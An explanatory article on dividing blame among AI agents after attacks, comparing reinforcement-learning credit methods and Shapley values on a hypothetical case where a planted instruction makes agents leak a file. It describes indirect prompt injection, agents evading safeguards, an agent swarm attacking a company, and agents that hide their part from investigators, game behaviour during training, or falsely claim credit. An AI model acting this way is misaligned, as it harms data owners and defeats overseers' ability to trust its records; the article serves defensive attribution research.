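# Credit assignment and threat attribution in multi-agent security

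## What has to be established after an attack that involves many agents?

Credit assignment means dividing a group's reward or loss among its members or their actions, usually to train them. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, and game theory has its own formulas for the same division, such as the Shapley value. Threat attribution means establishing which agents, and which people or organisations behind them, caused a harmful event. It comes from computer security, where investigators try to trace an intrusion to a machine and then to a person or a government. Both apply when many AI systems act together and do harm. In July 2026, for example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, by the count in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

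### Agents, principals and traces

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions, calls tools and exchanges messages with some autonomy. Most of the agents discussed here run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a browser or a file system, observes the result and starts again. Surrounding software translates the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The loop lets an agent change course when a step fails, but it also means that one bad input can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

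A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment, such as when one agent writes a file that another reads. Ten running copies of a single design count as ten agents, because each copy works from its own context and an investigator will want to know which one acted. Reid and colleagues conclude from conversations with companies that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connect their agents, apart from coding tools in which one agent hands sub-tasks to several others. Agents may still affect one another through a document, calendar or codebase that they happen to share, so an attack could travel between agents that nobody thought of as a system.

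The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that build one trace together. Each agent reads some part of the record so far and adds a message to it, and the choice of which agent goes next is also an entry. Few real systems can rely on such a complete record. An agent may have acted on a web page that has since changed, or on a stored memory that no log captured.

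### A leaked file

In a small hypothetical case, a company runs four agents. R reads incoming documents and reports on them. P is a planner that turns requests into jobs. E1 and E2 are executors that can access the company's files and send them outside. An outsider plants an instruction in a document, telling whoever reads it to send a certain confidential file to an outside address. R reads the document and passes the instruction to P, which turns it into a job and gives the job to both executors. E1 and E2 each send the file out.

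The file leaks if R, P and at least one executor act, and in this case all four agents acted. The outsider deceived R and P. R passed on the planted text as if it were legitimate, and P treated R's message as a genuine request. "Deceived" here means that the agents' outputs followed the outsider's text instead of their principal's wishes. The word implies nothing about what a language model believes. R and P are compromised agents, the usual term for agents that do harm because an attacker has deceived or altered them.

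Security researchers call this trick indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will later read. It works on real systems. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) used a single planted database entry to compromise several agents in turn, until one emailed employees' social security numbers to the attacker. Four of the five models they tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

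### Four questions

After the leak, the company will want to know what happened, what caused it, how much each agent contributed and who is answerable. People tend to use the word "attribution" for these questions without separating them. Reid and colleagues define it as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it, which covers more than one of the questions. They then divide it into causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) and principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action).

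An investigator has to establish the sequence of events from records: R opened the document, R wrote to P, P issued a job, and two copies of the file went out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct events and find their causes: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents seldom hold such material, because companies report to them voluntarily and usually leave out anything sensitive, including the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Events involving several agents are harder to reconstruct because each agent holds information only about its own part. If P kept no log, the investigator knows that a document was planted and that two copies of the file went out, but has to guess what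 happened in between.

Even a perfect record does not identify causes, because calling R's message a cause of the leak is a claim about a run that never took place, in which R ignored the planted text and the file stayed where it was. Agents' actions are also not the only possible causes. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the tools and information an agent meets in use; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads a situation or decides badly. When an injected prompt leaks someone's data, weak screening of inputs and malicious text on a web page can both be causes, and different people can fix them. In the leaked-file case, the decision to let the executors send confidential files outside the company was also a cause, though no agent made it. The two executors raise a different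 problem, because removing either one alone would not have prevented the leak.

Investigators have to establish how much each agent contributed, as a number or at least a ranking. Two investigators could agree on every cause of the leak and still disagree about the shares. The leak required both R and P, while either executor could have stood in for the other. Investigators can't determine from the logs whether E1's share should then be half of R's, less than half, or the same. They need a rule for assigning shares and a reason for preferring that rule to others.

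Only people and organisations can be held answerable for an attack. A company can shut an agent down or retrain it, but, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction it. Computer security investigators faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin imagines an intruder in Greece who reaches an American military computer in San Francisco through an 84-year-old woman's home computer in Arkansas. The intruder belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian security officer. The easiest machine to identify is the one in Arkansas, whose owner had no part in the attack. What an investigator should look for depends on how the victim wants to respond. The victim needs to identify a machine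 to block the traffic, a person to prosecute, or a government to make a diplomatic protest.

Another of Lin's examples is closer to the leaked file. An employee's spreadsheet disappears, and network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it. The supervisor denies deleting it, and may be lying, forgetful, or the victim of a trick. Lin calls for investigators to distinguish apparent from real responsibility, and R and P are like a supervisor who was tricked. Attacks on agents also involve more parties. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a chain from the model's developer through the operator who configures it, the user who makes a request, the agent, and its tools to the harmful action, with no link obviously responsible. An attacker can exploit this by designing the attack to spread responsibility as thinly as possible.

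Other fields deliberately keep some of these questions separate. The sole objective of an air accident investigation under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, is to help prevent further accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability. A similar separation might suit attacks involving agents, since a company that expects the investigator's report to decide who pays has a reason to share as few of its logs as it can.

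### What credit assignment is for

Of the four questions, credit assignment addresses only how much each agent contributed. A team of agents finishes a task and receives one score, which the training procedure has to turn into a separate training signal for each agent. For Chen and colleagues, this means estimating how much every message in the trace contributed. With one agent, the difficulty is identifying which earlier steps earned the score. Several agents add the difficulty of identifying whose steps those were. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, lists more things that might receive credit in teams of language models: roles, messages, tool calls, and a coordinating agent's decisions about whether to start further agents.

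Credit assignment aims to improve the team, and this affects what counts as a good answer. Suppose the company wanted to train its four agents on the leak. The most useful lesson might well be that R should stop passing on text in a document as if it were an instruction. A large negative score for R would then be a sound training signal, but it would be perverse to treat that score as an accusation, because R was the first agent the outsider deceived. The outsider would receive no score, because the procedure divides the loss only among members of the team.

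*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses similar mathematics for a purpose closer to an investigator's. It measures how far a team fell short of the best it could have done and divides the shortfall among its members as blame. Its stated aim is to evaluate contributions, not to help agents learn. But it still treats the agents as a cooperative team with a common return. If E2 had been working for the outsider from the start, the team's best result would be an odd standard to judge it by, since E2 did exactly what the outsider wanted.

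### Doubts about carrying the methods over

Some researchers in multi-agent security argue that existing methods will not transfer easily to attacks. They support this with reasoning rather than experiments, so the claim still needs testing.

Credit assignment assumes that the agents share an aim and that the reward is known. An attack often breaks both assumptions, but it is less clear how much this matters. Training needs a reward, because otherwise there is nothing to train the team towards, but dividing up a harm among the agents afterwards may need less. In the leaked-file case, an investigator can say, for any group of the four agents, whether the file would have leaked if only that group had acted, regardless of whose side each agent was on. Putting a value on the loss is harder, because the company, its customers and the outsider would all value the leak differently.

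Investigators can also use tools that flag departures from an agent's usual behaviour, or that model which agent influenced which and estimate what would have happened had one of them acted otherwise. Language models can summarise logs too long for people to read. The same researchers accept that unusual behaviour does not establish responsibility, but their main objection is that all these tools depend on agents participating honestly. A malicious agent can word its messages to hide its part, or change its behaviour to avoid detection. This undermines the counterfactual baseline, meaning the result an investigator would have expected had the agent acted differently. The objection matters little for R and P, since a deceived agent can still leave a truthful record of what it did. It would matter a great deal if the outsider controlled E1 and E1 wrote its own log.

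It can also be unclear who is an insider. This is clear when all four agents are inside one company, but suppose that R belonged to a supplier. Reid and colleagues observe that, by default, each organisation's logs and monitoring are separate from everyone else's. The company would see R's message arrive but not the document that led R to send it, so R would look like the attacker.

Finally, the researchers hold that some failures have no guilty agent. The fault may lie in unsafe design, in tampered software from a supplier, or in conditions that differ from those the agents met in training. An investigation that looks only for culprits will then accuse a harmless agent and leave the fault in place. This seems to me the least controversial of the claims, at least in principle. Reid and colleagues describe "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions,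 with no decisive step, and can be attributed only to the whole set of agents. Something similar happened with a single model in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the harm in combination. We don't know how common such cases are among agents, because companies publish so little about their failures.

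As a remedy, these researchers favour a record that agents cannot later disown, with digital signatures on messages, trustworthy timestamps and identifiers that investigators can trace. For the leaked file, such a record would largely establish what each of the four agents did. P's signature would prove that the job came from P, but it could not show that P had been deceived.

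## How does reinforcement learning assign credit, and why is the result not a measure of blame?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A value function predicts the total reward that will follow from a situation, or from a particular action in it, if the agents keep using their current policies. Training usually involves running a task many thousands of times while improving these predictions and shifting the policy towards actions that turn out better than predicted.

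Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier steps led to a delayed reward. In a team, the agents' individual contributions must also be worked out. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes this second problem to agents' inability to determine their own contribution to a joint reward. The problem is harder when each agent sees little of what the others do.

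The simplest approach is to give every agent the whole team's reward and let repetition average out the noise. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can fail in a two-player football team rewarded by the number of goals it scores. If one player shoots better, the other's shots tend to lower the team's score, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. In the leaked-file case, all four agents would receive the same penalty, and so would a fifth agent that had spent the day booking meeting rooms.

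Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score each agent separately. To compare these methods on the leaked file, suppose all four agents choose at once. R either forwards the planted instruction or ignores it, P either issues the job or doesn't, and each executor either sends the file or doesn't. The reward is −1 if the file leaks and 0 otherwise. In the original story P acted after R, but having them act at the same time makes it easy to change one agent's action while holding the others fixed.

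### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, worked on computer networks in which an agent at each router decides where to send traffic. A router that picks the quickest path for its own packets may slow down everyone else's. Their solution was to score each agent by the difference it made to the whole system:

D = r(what everyone did) − r(the same, but with this agent's action replaced by a default)

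One version is called the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, because computing it is like asking how things would have gone if the agent had never existed.

The default action here is to do nothing. With all four agents acting, the reward is −1. If R had done nothing, the reward would have been 0, so R's score is −1 − 0 = −1. P's score is also −1. If E1 had done nothing, E2 would still have sent the file, so E1's score is −1 − (−1) = 0, and so is E2's. The scores add up to −2 although the company lost only 1, and the two agents that sent the file out receive no penalty.

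These numbers are fine as training signals. The second term in the formula doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its score raises the team's reward by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer proved this, and in their simulations, routers that used the usual shortest-path rule had costs up to 32% higher than routers trained on an approximation of these scores.

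The proof works for any default, which is a problem for reading the score as blame. If R's default is instead "forward the instruction", forwarding earns 0 and ignoring the instruction earns +1, where before they earned −1 and 0. The gap is still 1, so R would learn the same lesson, but if the score is read as blame, R has gone from bearing the whole loss to bearing none of it. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* favors one default over another based on how easily agents learn from it. The default that usually worked best was close to an average of all the agent's possible moves, even where no agent could make such a move.

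When events unfold over time, Wolpert and Tumer set everything the agent influenced to a fixed value and leave the rest of the history unchanged, even if the combination could never have occurred. The comparison therefore isn't quite a claim about what would have happened, either. They regard this as a strength because nobody has to work out how the system would have evolved, but an investigator who asks what P would have done without R's message does have to work that out.

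### An agent's own habits as the baseline

Difference rewards usually require a simulator that can supply the second term, and somebody has to choose the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method, COMA, that avoids both. During training, one value function known as the critic sees everything the agents do and learns to predict the team's reward from their joint action. COMA then compares what an agent did with the average of what it might have done, weighted by how often it would have done each thing. For R, the result, called the advantage, is:

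A = Q(what all four did) − Σ π(x) · Q(the same, but with R doing x)

Q is the critic's prediction, x ranges over the actions available to R, and π(x) is the probability that R's policy chooses x.

Suppose the critic has learned the rewards correctly and R forwards such instructions 90% of the time. The baseline, the second term in the formula, is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9. R did forward the instruction, so its advantage is −1 − (−0.9) = −0.1. If R forwarded such instructions only 1% of the time, its advantage would be −0.99. If R always forwarded them, the baseline would be −1 and the advantage would be 0. P's advantage depends in the same way on how often P takes the action it took. Each executor's advantage is 0 however it usually acts, because the other executor sends the file anyway.

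Learning depends on the gap between the scores of R's possible actions, which stays the same however often R forwards. When R forwards 90% of the time, forwarding scores −0.1 and ignoring scores +0.9. At 1%, the scores are −0.99 and +0.01. The method can therefore penalise a bad habit lightly and still improve the agent. Foerster and colleagues show that the baseline doesn't change, on average, the direction in which training pushes the policy, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any baseline would do as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The baseline's main use is to reduce noise. An agent that always forwards never discovers what ignoring would have earned, so it has nothing to learn from, which is one reason training procedures commonly make agents try random actions now and then.

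The advantage is a perverse measure of blame because it compares an agent's action with that agent's own past conduct. A consistent attacker, or a compromised agent that obeys every planted instruction, gets no blame, while an agent that resists ninety-nine planted instructions and obeys the hundredth is blamed for nearly the whole loss.

The obvious repair is to use a better standard. Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose aim is to apportion blame, compare an agent's policy with the best policy it could have followed while the others kept to theirs. One of the measures they study is simply the improvement the agent could have made in the team's expected reward. If the other three agents always act, this reverses the order of the scores:

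| How often R forwards planted instructions | COMA advantage when R forwards | COMA advantage when R ignores | Improvement R could have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | −0.99 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% of the time | −0.10 | +0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always | 0 | +1.00 (never happens) | 1.00 |

The last column fits most people's sense of which agent is more dangerous, but it describes R's general conduct rather than this leak. An agent that forwards 1% of the time scores 0.01 even on the day its one lapse lets the file out.

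### Splitting up the value function

COMA's critic has to cope with every combination of the agents' actions, which becomes hard with more than a handful of agents. The method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, value-decomposition networks or VDN, builds the team's value function out of one small function per agent:

Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has seen and done. The training procedure compares the sum of the Qᵢ with the team's reward and adjusts them all together. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own Qᵢ, which also gives the highest sum.

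Dividing the team's value into one number per agent does not divide responsibility, though the two look alike. The leaked file shows why. Suppose R and P have acted, so only the executors matter. The reward is 0 if neither sends the file and −1 if one or both do. No sum of two separate scores can match this, because if either agent sending alone lowers the sum by 1, both sending must lower it by 2. Trained on data in which each executor sends the file half the time, VDN's closest fit would be −1.25 for both sending and −0.25 for neither.

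Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) derived the value of each agent's part in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, assuming that the agents act independently and try every action. Each part is roughly the average reward that followed the agent's action, minus a share of the overall average. It therefore depends on what the other agents were doing when the data was collected. In the half-and-half data, E1's part is 0.5 lower for sending the file than for not sending it. If both executors sent the file 90% of the time, the difference would be only 0.1, even though E1's action and the rule that decides whether the file leaks would be the same.

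Wang and colleagues also found that the data doesn't completely determine each agent's part. Adding any amount to one agent's part and subtracting it from another's fits the data equally well. In the half-and-half case, E1 and E2 might each have −0.625 for sending, or E1 might have −1.625 and E2 +0.375. The total is the same, and the agents make the same choices, because the amount applies equally to all of an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues reasonably ignore this amount when studying how agents learn, but an investigator couldn't, because changing it can move the blame from one executor to the other.

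QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) present in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the sum with a more flexible combination. A small neural network mixes the individual values, subject to one condition:

∂Q(team)/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising one agent's value must never lower the team's value. QMIX enforces this by restricting the mixing network to non-negative weights, which ensures that the agents' separate best choices form the team's best choice. QMIX did better than both VDN and COMA in the StarCraft II combat tasks that Rashid and colleagues tested it on.

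QMIX can represent the leak exactly, because sending the file never makes matters better, whatever the other executor does. It fails when an agent's best action depends on what another is doing at the same moment. Suppose two agents must either both switch to a new encryption key or both keep the old one. Each should switch only if the other does, so no single ranking of one agent's actions is always correct. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the condition and relies on the learning process to coordinate the agents' choices. That may well produce better teams, but it makes the individual values harder to interpret, since a higher value for one agent could now go with a lower value for the team. Rashid and colleagues point out that even in VDN, an individual value doesn't by itself estimate any expected reward.

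Most of these results arise because all three families of methods train by comparing a single agent's possible actions, which lets the designer put the zero point wherever learning is easiest. Blame requires comparing agents with each other and with some standard of innocence, and both comparisons depend on where zero is. When every possible joint action earns the same reward, VDN gives each of n agents 1/n of it under Wang and colleagues' formula, while COMA gives each agent nothing. If the file would have leaked whatever the four agents did, VDN would assign each agent a quarter of the loss and COMA would assign them none of it. Neither answer is a mistake for training, because adding the same constant to the credit for each of an agent's actions doesn't change which action it should prefer.

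### Aims, rewards and one-off events

These methods also need information that an investigator may not have. All of them assume a shared reward. COMA and value decomposition need a value function learned over many episodes, but a leak usually happens once. COMA also needs each agent's policy. The company can estimate its own agents' policies by running them again, if it has kept the same models and inputs, but it can't sample the policy of an agent that belongs to the outsider. For this situation, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose the rule that an agent should never receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure of its policy. They name the rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

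*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) raises the two objections mentioned earlier, about shared aims and known rewards. The objection about aims barely affects difference rewards. If E2 had been working for the outsider, its score would still be 0 and R's would still be −1. If the investigator instead used the outsider's gain as the reward, with +1 for a leak, R and P would each get +1 and the executors 0. Those scores would fairly reflect which agents were indispensable to the attack.

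*Open Challenges* also describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues that measures success by the attacker's aims. They combined Claude 3 Opus, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been removed. The pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each model alone did so in less than 3%. By the logic of difference rewards, each model contributed more than 40 percentage points, even though Claude had been trained to refuse such tasks. The two contributions add up to more than 80 points, which exceeds the pair's actual success rate, and they don't account for the fact that Claude saw only harmless-looking fragments of the task.

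Methods that learn from past behaviour are more vulnerable to hostile agents. An attacker's agent could behave well while the critic is learning and badly afterwards, so that the critic's predictions are wrong when they matter. It could also behave badly all the time and receive zero credit under COMA. Against difference rewards, it could arrange for a second agent to do the same harm, as the two executors did by accident. QMIX has a related restriction, because Rashid and colleagues assume a non-adversarial environment, in which each situation has a fixed best response. Against an opponent who adapts, the best policy may have to be unpredictable, as when a guard varies the times of the rounds.

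The objection about rewards is more serious. In training, the designer writes the reward in advance and can revise it if the agents learn the wrong thing. After a leak, someone has to write it already knowing who the suspects are. The −1 in this example stands for "the file leaked". If the company counted each copy sent out as a separate loss of 1, the reward would be −2, R and P would each score −2, and each executor would go from 0 to −1. Counting copies makes sense if each one went to a different buyer, but not if both went to the same address. How the company describes the harm therefore determines whether the executors are assigned any of it, and no amount of data about the agents would show which description was right.

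### Teams of language models

Language models made the older formulas awkward to apply. COMA sums over all the actions an agent could have taken, which is feasible for a StarCraft unit with a short list of moves. When the action is a whole message, there are too many alternatives to list. Some recent methods therefore went back to giving every message in a run the same score. Li, Tian and colleagues warn in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) that such shared rewards can encourage free-riding, where an agent collects the reward while others do the work.

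A team that communicates only through a recorded text trace can restart from any point in it. Chen and colleagues' method, C3, uses this to assign credit to individual messages. It takes the trace up to a given message, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. It repeats this several times per alternative because the models' outputs vary between runs. The credit for a message is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no other method in its collection that estimated counterfactual credit for each message. It also notes that the computation required grows with the length of the trace.

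Chen and colleagues used a method called C3 to train a team of two small models, one that writes a plan for solving a mathematics problem and one that writes the solution. The team scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, against 74.5% for a method that gives every message the same score and 69.3% for one with a learned critic. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, C3 and the equal-score method tied at 93.4%. A separate check is more relevant to attribution because it tests the credit itself rather than the resulting team. The researchers ranked alternative messages by running each one 16 times and used this ranking as a reference. C3, with 4 runs per message, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two independent 16-run references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room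 to do better.

C3's rankings were less consistent in larger teams. Chen and colleagues split its runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives for a team's first message in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for the two-agent chain, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the rankings were practically random. The main reason was that the alternatives barely differed in value. The opening agent in the ten-agent chain only reads the problem, and rewording its message has little effect on the answer. R also comes first in its chain, but whether it forwards the planted instruction decides the outcome. C3 might therefore find R's message much more easily than these figures suggest, though nobody has shown this for a real attack.

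Like COMA, C3 is a weak measure of blame because it draws the alternatives from the agent's own policy. If R always forwards planted instructions, every alternative forwards them too, every run ends in a leak, and R's credit is 0. Even if R forwards them only 90% of the time, four sampled alternatives will all forward the instruction about two times in three. The credit is exact in the sense Chen and colleagues intend because, with enough runs, it converges on the correct measure of whether R did better or worse than R usually does.

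Removing the agent altogether avoids this problem. Li and colleagues credit an agent with the difference between the team's result with it and without it, which is a difference reward with silence as the default. R would then get negative credit for the leak, however consistent its habits. Chen and colleagues object that deleting an agent changes what every later agent reads, so the difference reflects the value of the agent's presence, not of the message it sent. They show that this shifts all of an agent's scores at a given point by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of its alternatives but distorts comparisons between agents. This matters to an investigator because no documents reach P without R, and any agent on the path to the harm would look equally guilty, including one that had passed on an ordinary request in good faith. In Li and colleagues' tests with two agents, credit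 by removal often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied with the model and the dataset.

Methods that need less computation let a language model judge each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes CriticSearch, in which a separate model that has seen the correct answer scores every query in a completed search. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank the available evidence from weakest to strongest: indirect signs of progress, evidence of which information fed into which later step, and the results of changing a step and running the task again. The strongest evidence is often the hardest to get. Text history alone can't restore a deleted database, and Chen and colleagues say their guarantee lapses whenever something outside the record affects what happens next. Such gaps are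 common in security incidents but rare in mathematics problems.

Scoring agents by their contribution could also change how they behave. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) expects that training agents with rewards based on how much they are judged to have contributed would invite free-riding, false claims of credit, and attempts to obscure work so that other agents can't take credit for it. For example, if research agents can all see one another's changes to a shared codebase and training rewards the best contributions, they might start to disguise theirs. In Anderson's view, adding another model to watch for such behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because agents would learn to do it more subtly for as long as it increased their reward.

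Anderson presents this as a prediction, and the post reports no experiment in which it happened. The risk probably depends on how the training procedure assigns credit. Li and colleagues also tested a method in which agents evaluate themselves and each other, so an agent could gain directly by overstating its contribution. They limit the weight of these evaluations so that the externally checked result counts most. With C3, an agent gets no credit for a boast in a message unless the boast changes the final answer. If Anderson is right, the effects would reach beyond training, because investigators rely on what agents write about their own work. Agents that had learned to exaggerate or disguise their contributions would leave traces that are harder to trust, even when no attacker was involved.

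## Can game theory divide the blame fairly?

Difference rewards compare what happened with a run in which a single agent acted differently, so they assign the whole loss to R, the whole loss again to P, and nothing to the two executors. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together, has a formula that considers every possible group and gives each player a share, with the shares adding up to exactly the total. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to work out what each player could expect to gain from a game. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to split a team's score among language-model agents and treats a negative share as a sign that an agent made the team worse. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it to divide responsibility for failed tasks among agents.

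### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a number to every group of them. In economics, v(S) is usually the profit that group S could make without the others. Here it is the harm that S would do if only its members acted. In the leaked-file case, v(S) is 1 if S contains R, P and at least one executor, and 0 otherwise.

Imagine that the agents join one at a time, in a random order. An agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which v rises when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

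φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, where n is the total number of agents and |S| is the number in S. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Four agents can join in 24 orders. E1 completes the leak only if R and P have already joined and E2 has not, which happens in 2 orders, so E1's share is 2/24, or 1/12. E2's share is the same. R completes the leak if it joins last (6 orders), or if it joins third after P and one executor (4 orders), so R's share is 10/24, or 5/12. P's share is also 5/12. The shares add up to 1. The agents that sent the file now bear some of the loss.

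*Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives three axioms: efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Later authors usually list four, splitting efficiency in two and replacing linearity with additivity. The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies them all. The axioms are easy to accept when partners divide a profit, but they have odder consequences when applied to harm.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, so the players on the list bear all of the harm, even if much of it came from bad luck or from somebody who isn't on the list. In the calculation above, the outsider bears none of the loss.

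The null-player axiom assigns zero blame to any player that never changes a group's value by joining it. This clears the agent that spent the day booking meeting rooms and also an agent that tried to send the file with an expired password, although most people would hold that attempt against whoever ran the agent.

Under symmetry, players that make the same difference to every group get equal shares. If E1 had been working for the outsider while E2 followed its instructions in good faith, each would still get 1/12, because v doesn't depend on intentions.

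Additivity means that if a harm is the sum of two smaller harms, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in those two, so investigators can divide each loss separately. Suppose the company again counts each copy of the file as a loss of 1. R, P and E1 were all necessary for one copy, so each gets 1/3 of that loss. R, P and E2 likewise each get 1/3 of the other. These shares add up to 2/3 each for R and P and 1/3 for each executor, out of a total of 2. Counting copies instead of leaks doubles each executor's proportion of the blame, from 1/12 to 1/6.

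A critic who rejects additivity may still have to accept the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate Peyton Young's result that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and an axiom that replaces additivity. This axiom requires that an agent's share depend only on its own marginal contributions and never fall when they rise.

### The cost of calculating it

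An exact calculation needs the value of every group, and n agents form 2ⁿ groups. Four agents form 16 groups, twenty form about a million, and the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face form a number of groups with 211 digits. A simple rule for v, like the one for the leaked file, allows shortcuts. With language models, investigators usually have to rerun the system several times to find the value of each group.

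Investigators can reduce the work by drawing some orders at random and averaging each agent's marginal contributions over that sample. With 1,000 random orders, an estimate of E1's share would typically miss the true value of 0.083 by about 0.009, and quadrupling the number of orders would halve the error.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses sampling to divide the blame for a failure among the steps of one agent's run. The method keeps some steps fixed, has the agent choose the others again, and counts how often the run still fails. In an artificial test, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step about 0. Testing one step at a time overstated the total. Shah used simulated tools because repeating a step that issues a refund would issue a second refund.

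Even in small systems, the full division can take a lot of computation. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) divided losses in a simulated payment system among delayed, duplicated and lost messages. The Shapley calculation took an average of 280 replays per case, compared with 2.3 to find a smallest set of messages whose repair would have prevented the loss. A company that only wants to know what to fix has little reason to calculate each message's share.

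*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that avoids reruns. A language model reads one trace and works out which statements supported which parts of the final answer, and the method calculates shares from that map. In a test on 50 medical questions, with three agents working independently, it needed one run per question, while the exact calculation needed seven. Its rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones. The method sometimes overlooked one of two parallel paths to the same result, which would matter in the leaked-file case. If it missed the path through E2, it would give E1 a third of the blame and E2 none.

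Jiang and colleagues also planted false statements in each agent's output in turn and compared the damage with the credit the agent had earned in normal operation. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a mean correlation of 0.87 for moderate and severe falsehoods. But some agents that contributed little could still make the whole team fail, because they had control over what the others did. Low credit in normal operation is therefore weak evidence that an agent would be harmless if an attacker controlled it.

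### More copies, less blame

With one executor, R, P and the executor would each bear a third of the loss. With two, R and P would each bear 5/12. With three, R and P would each bear 9/20 and each executor would bear 1/30. In general, k executors together bear 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the loss, so ten would together bear about 1.5%. R and P do the same thing in every case, yet each extra executor shifts more blame onto these two agents, which the outsider deceived.

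This makes sense as a guide to repairs, because fixing one executor helps less when there are more of them. It makes less sense as a measure of fault, because agents are easy to copy, and whoever runs the executors could reduce their combined share of the blame by running more.

Dividing the executor's job into stages has the opposite effect. If one agent fetched the file and another sent it, all four agents would be necessary and each would bear 1/4 of the loss. These two agents would together bear half, compared with a third for a single executor and a combined sixth for two interchangeable ones. How a developer organises the work can therefore triple the blame for the same act.

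Jiang and colleagues mention older variants of the formula that could help, including Guillermo Owen's rule for players who form unions in advance. If the two executors form a union, Owen's rule first gives R, P and the union a third each, then divides the union's third equally, so each executor bears 1/6. Adding copies to the union no longer changes what R and P bear. The investigator still has to decide who belongs together. This is easy for two copies of one agent doing the same job, but harder if the executors use different models, come from different suppliers or have different instructions.

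### Who is a player, and what is absence?

The outsider started the attack, so an investigator might reasonably add the outsider to the game. The file now leaks only if the outsider, R, P and at least one executor act. The outsider, R and P get 3/10 each, and each executor gets 1/20. The attacker and the two agents it deceived get equal shares because the leak required all three. More evidence about the deception wouldn't change this, since v depends only on whether the file leaks.

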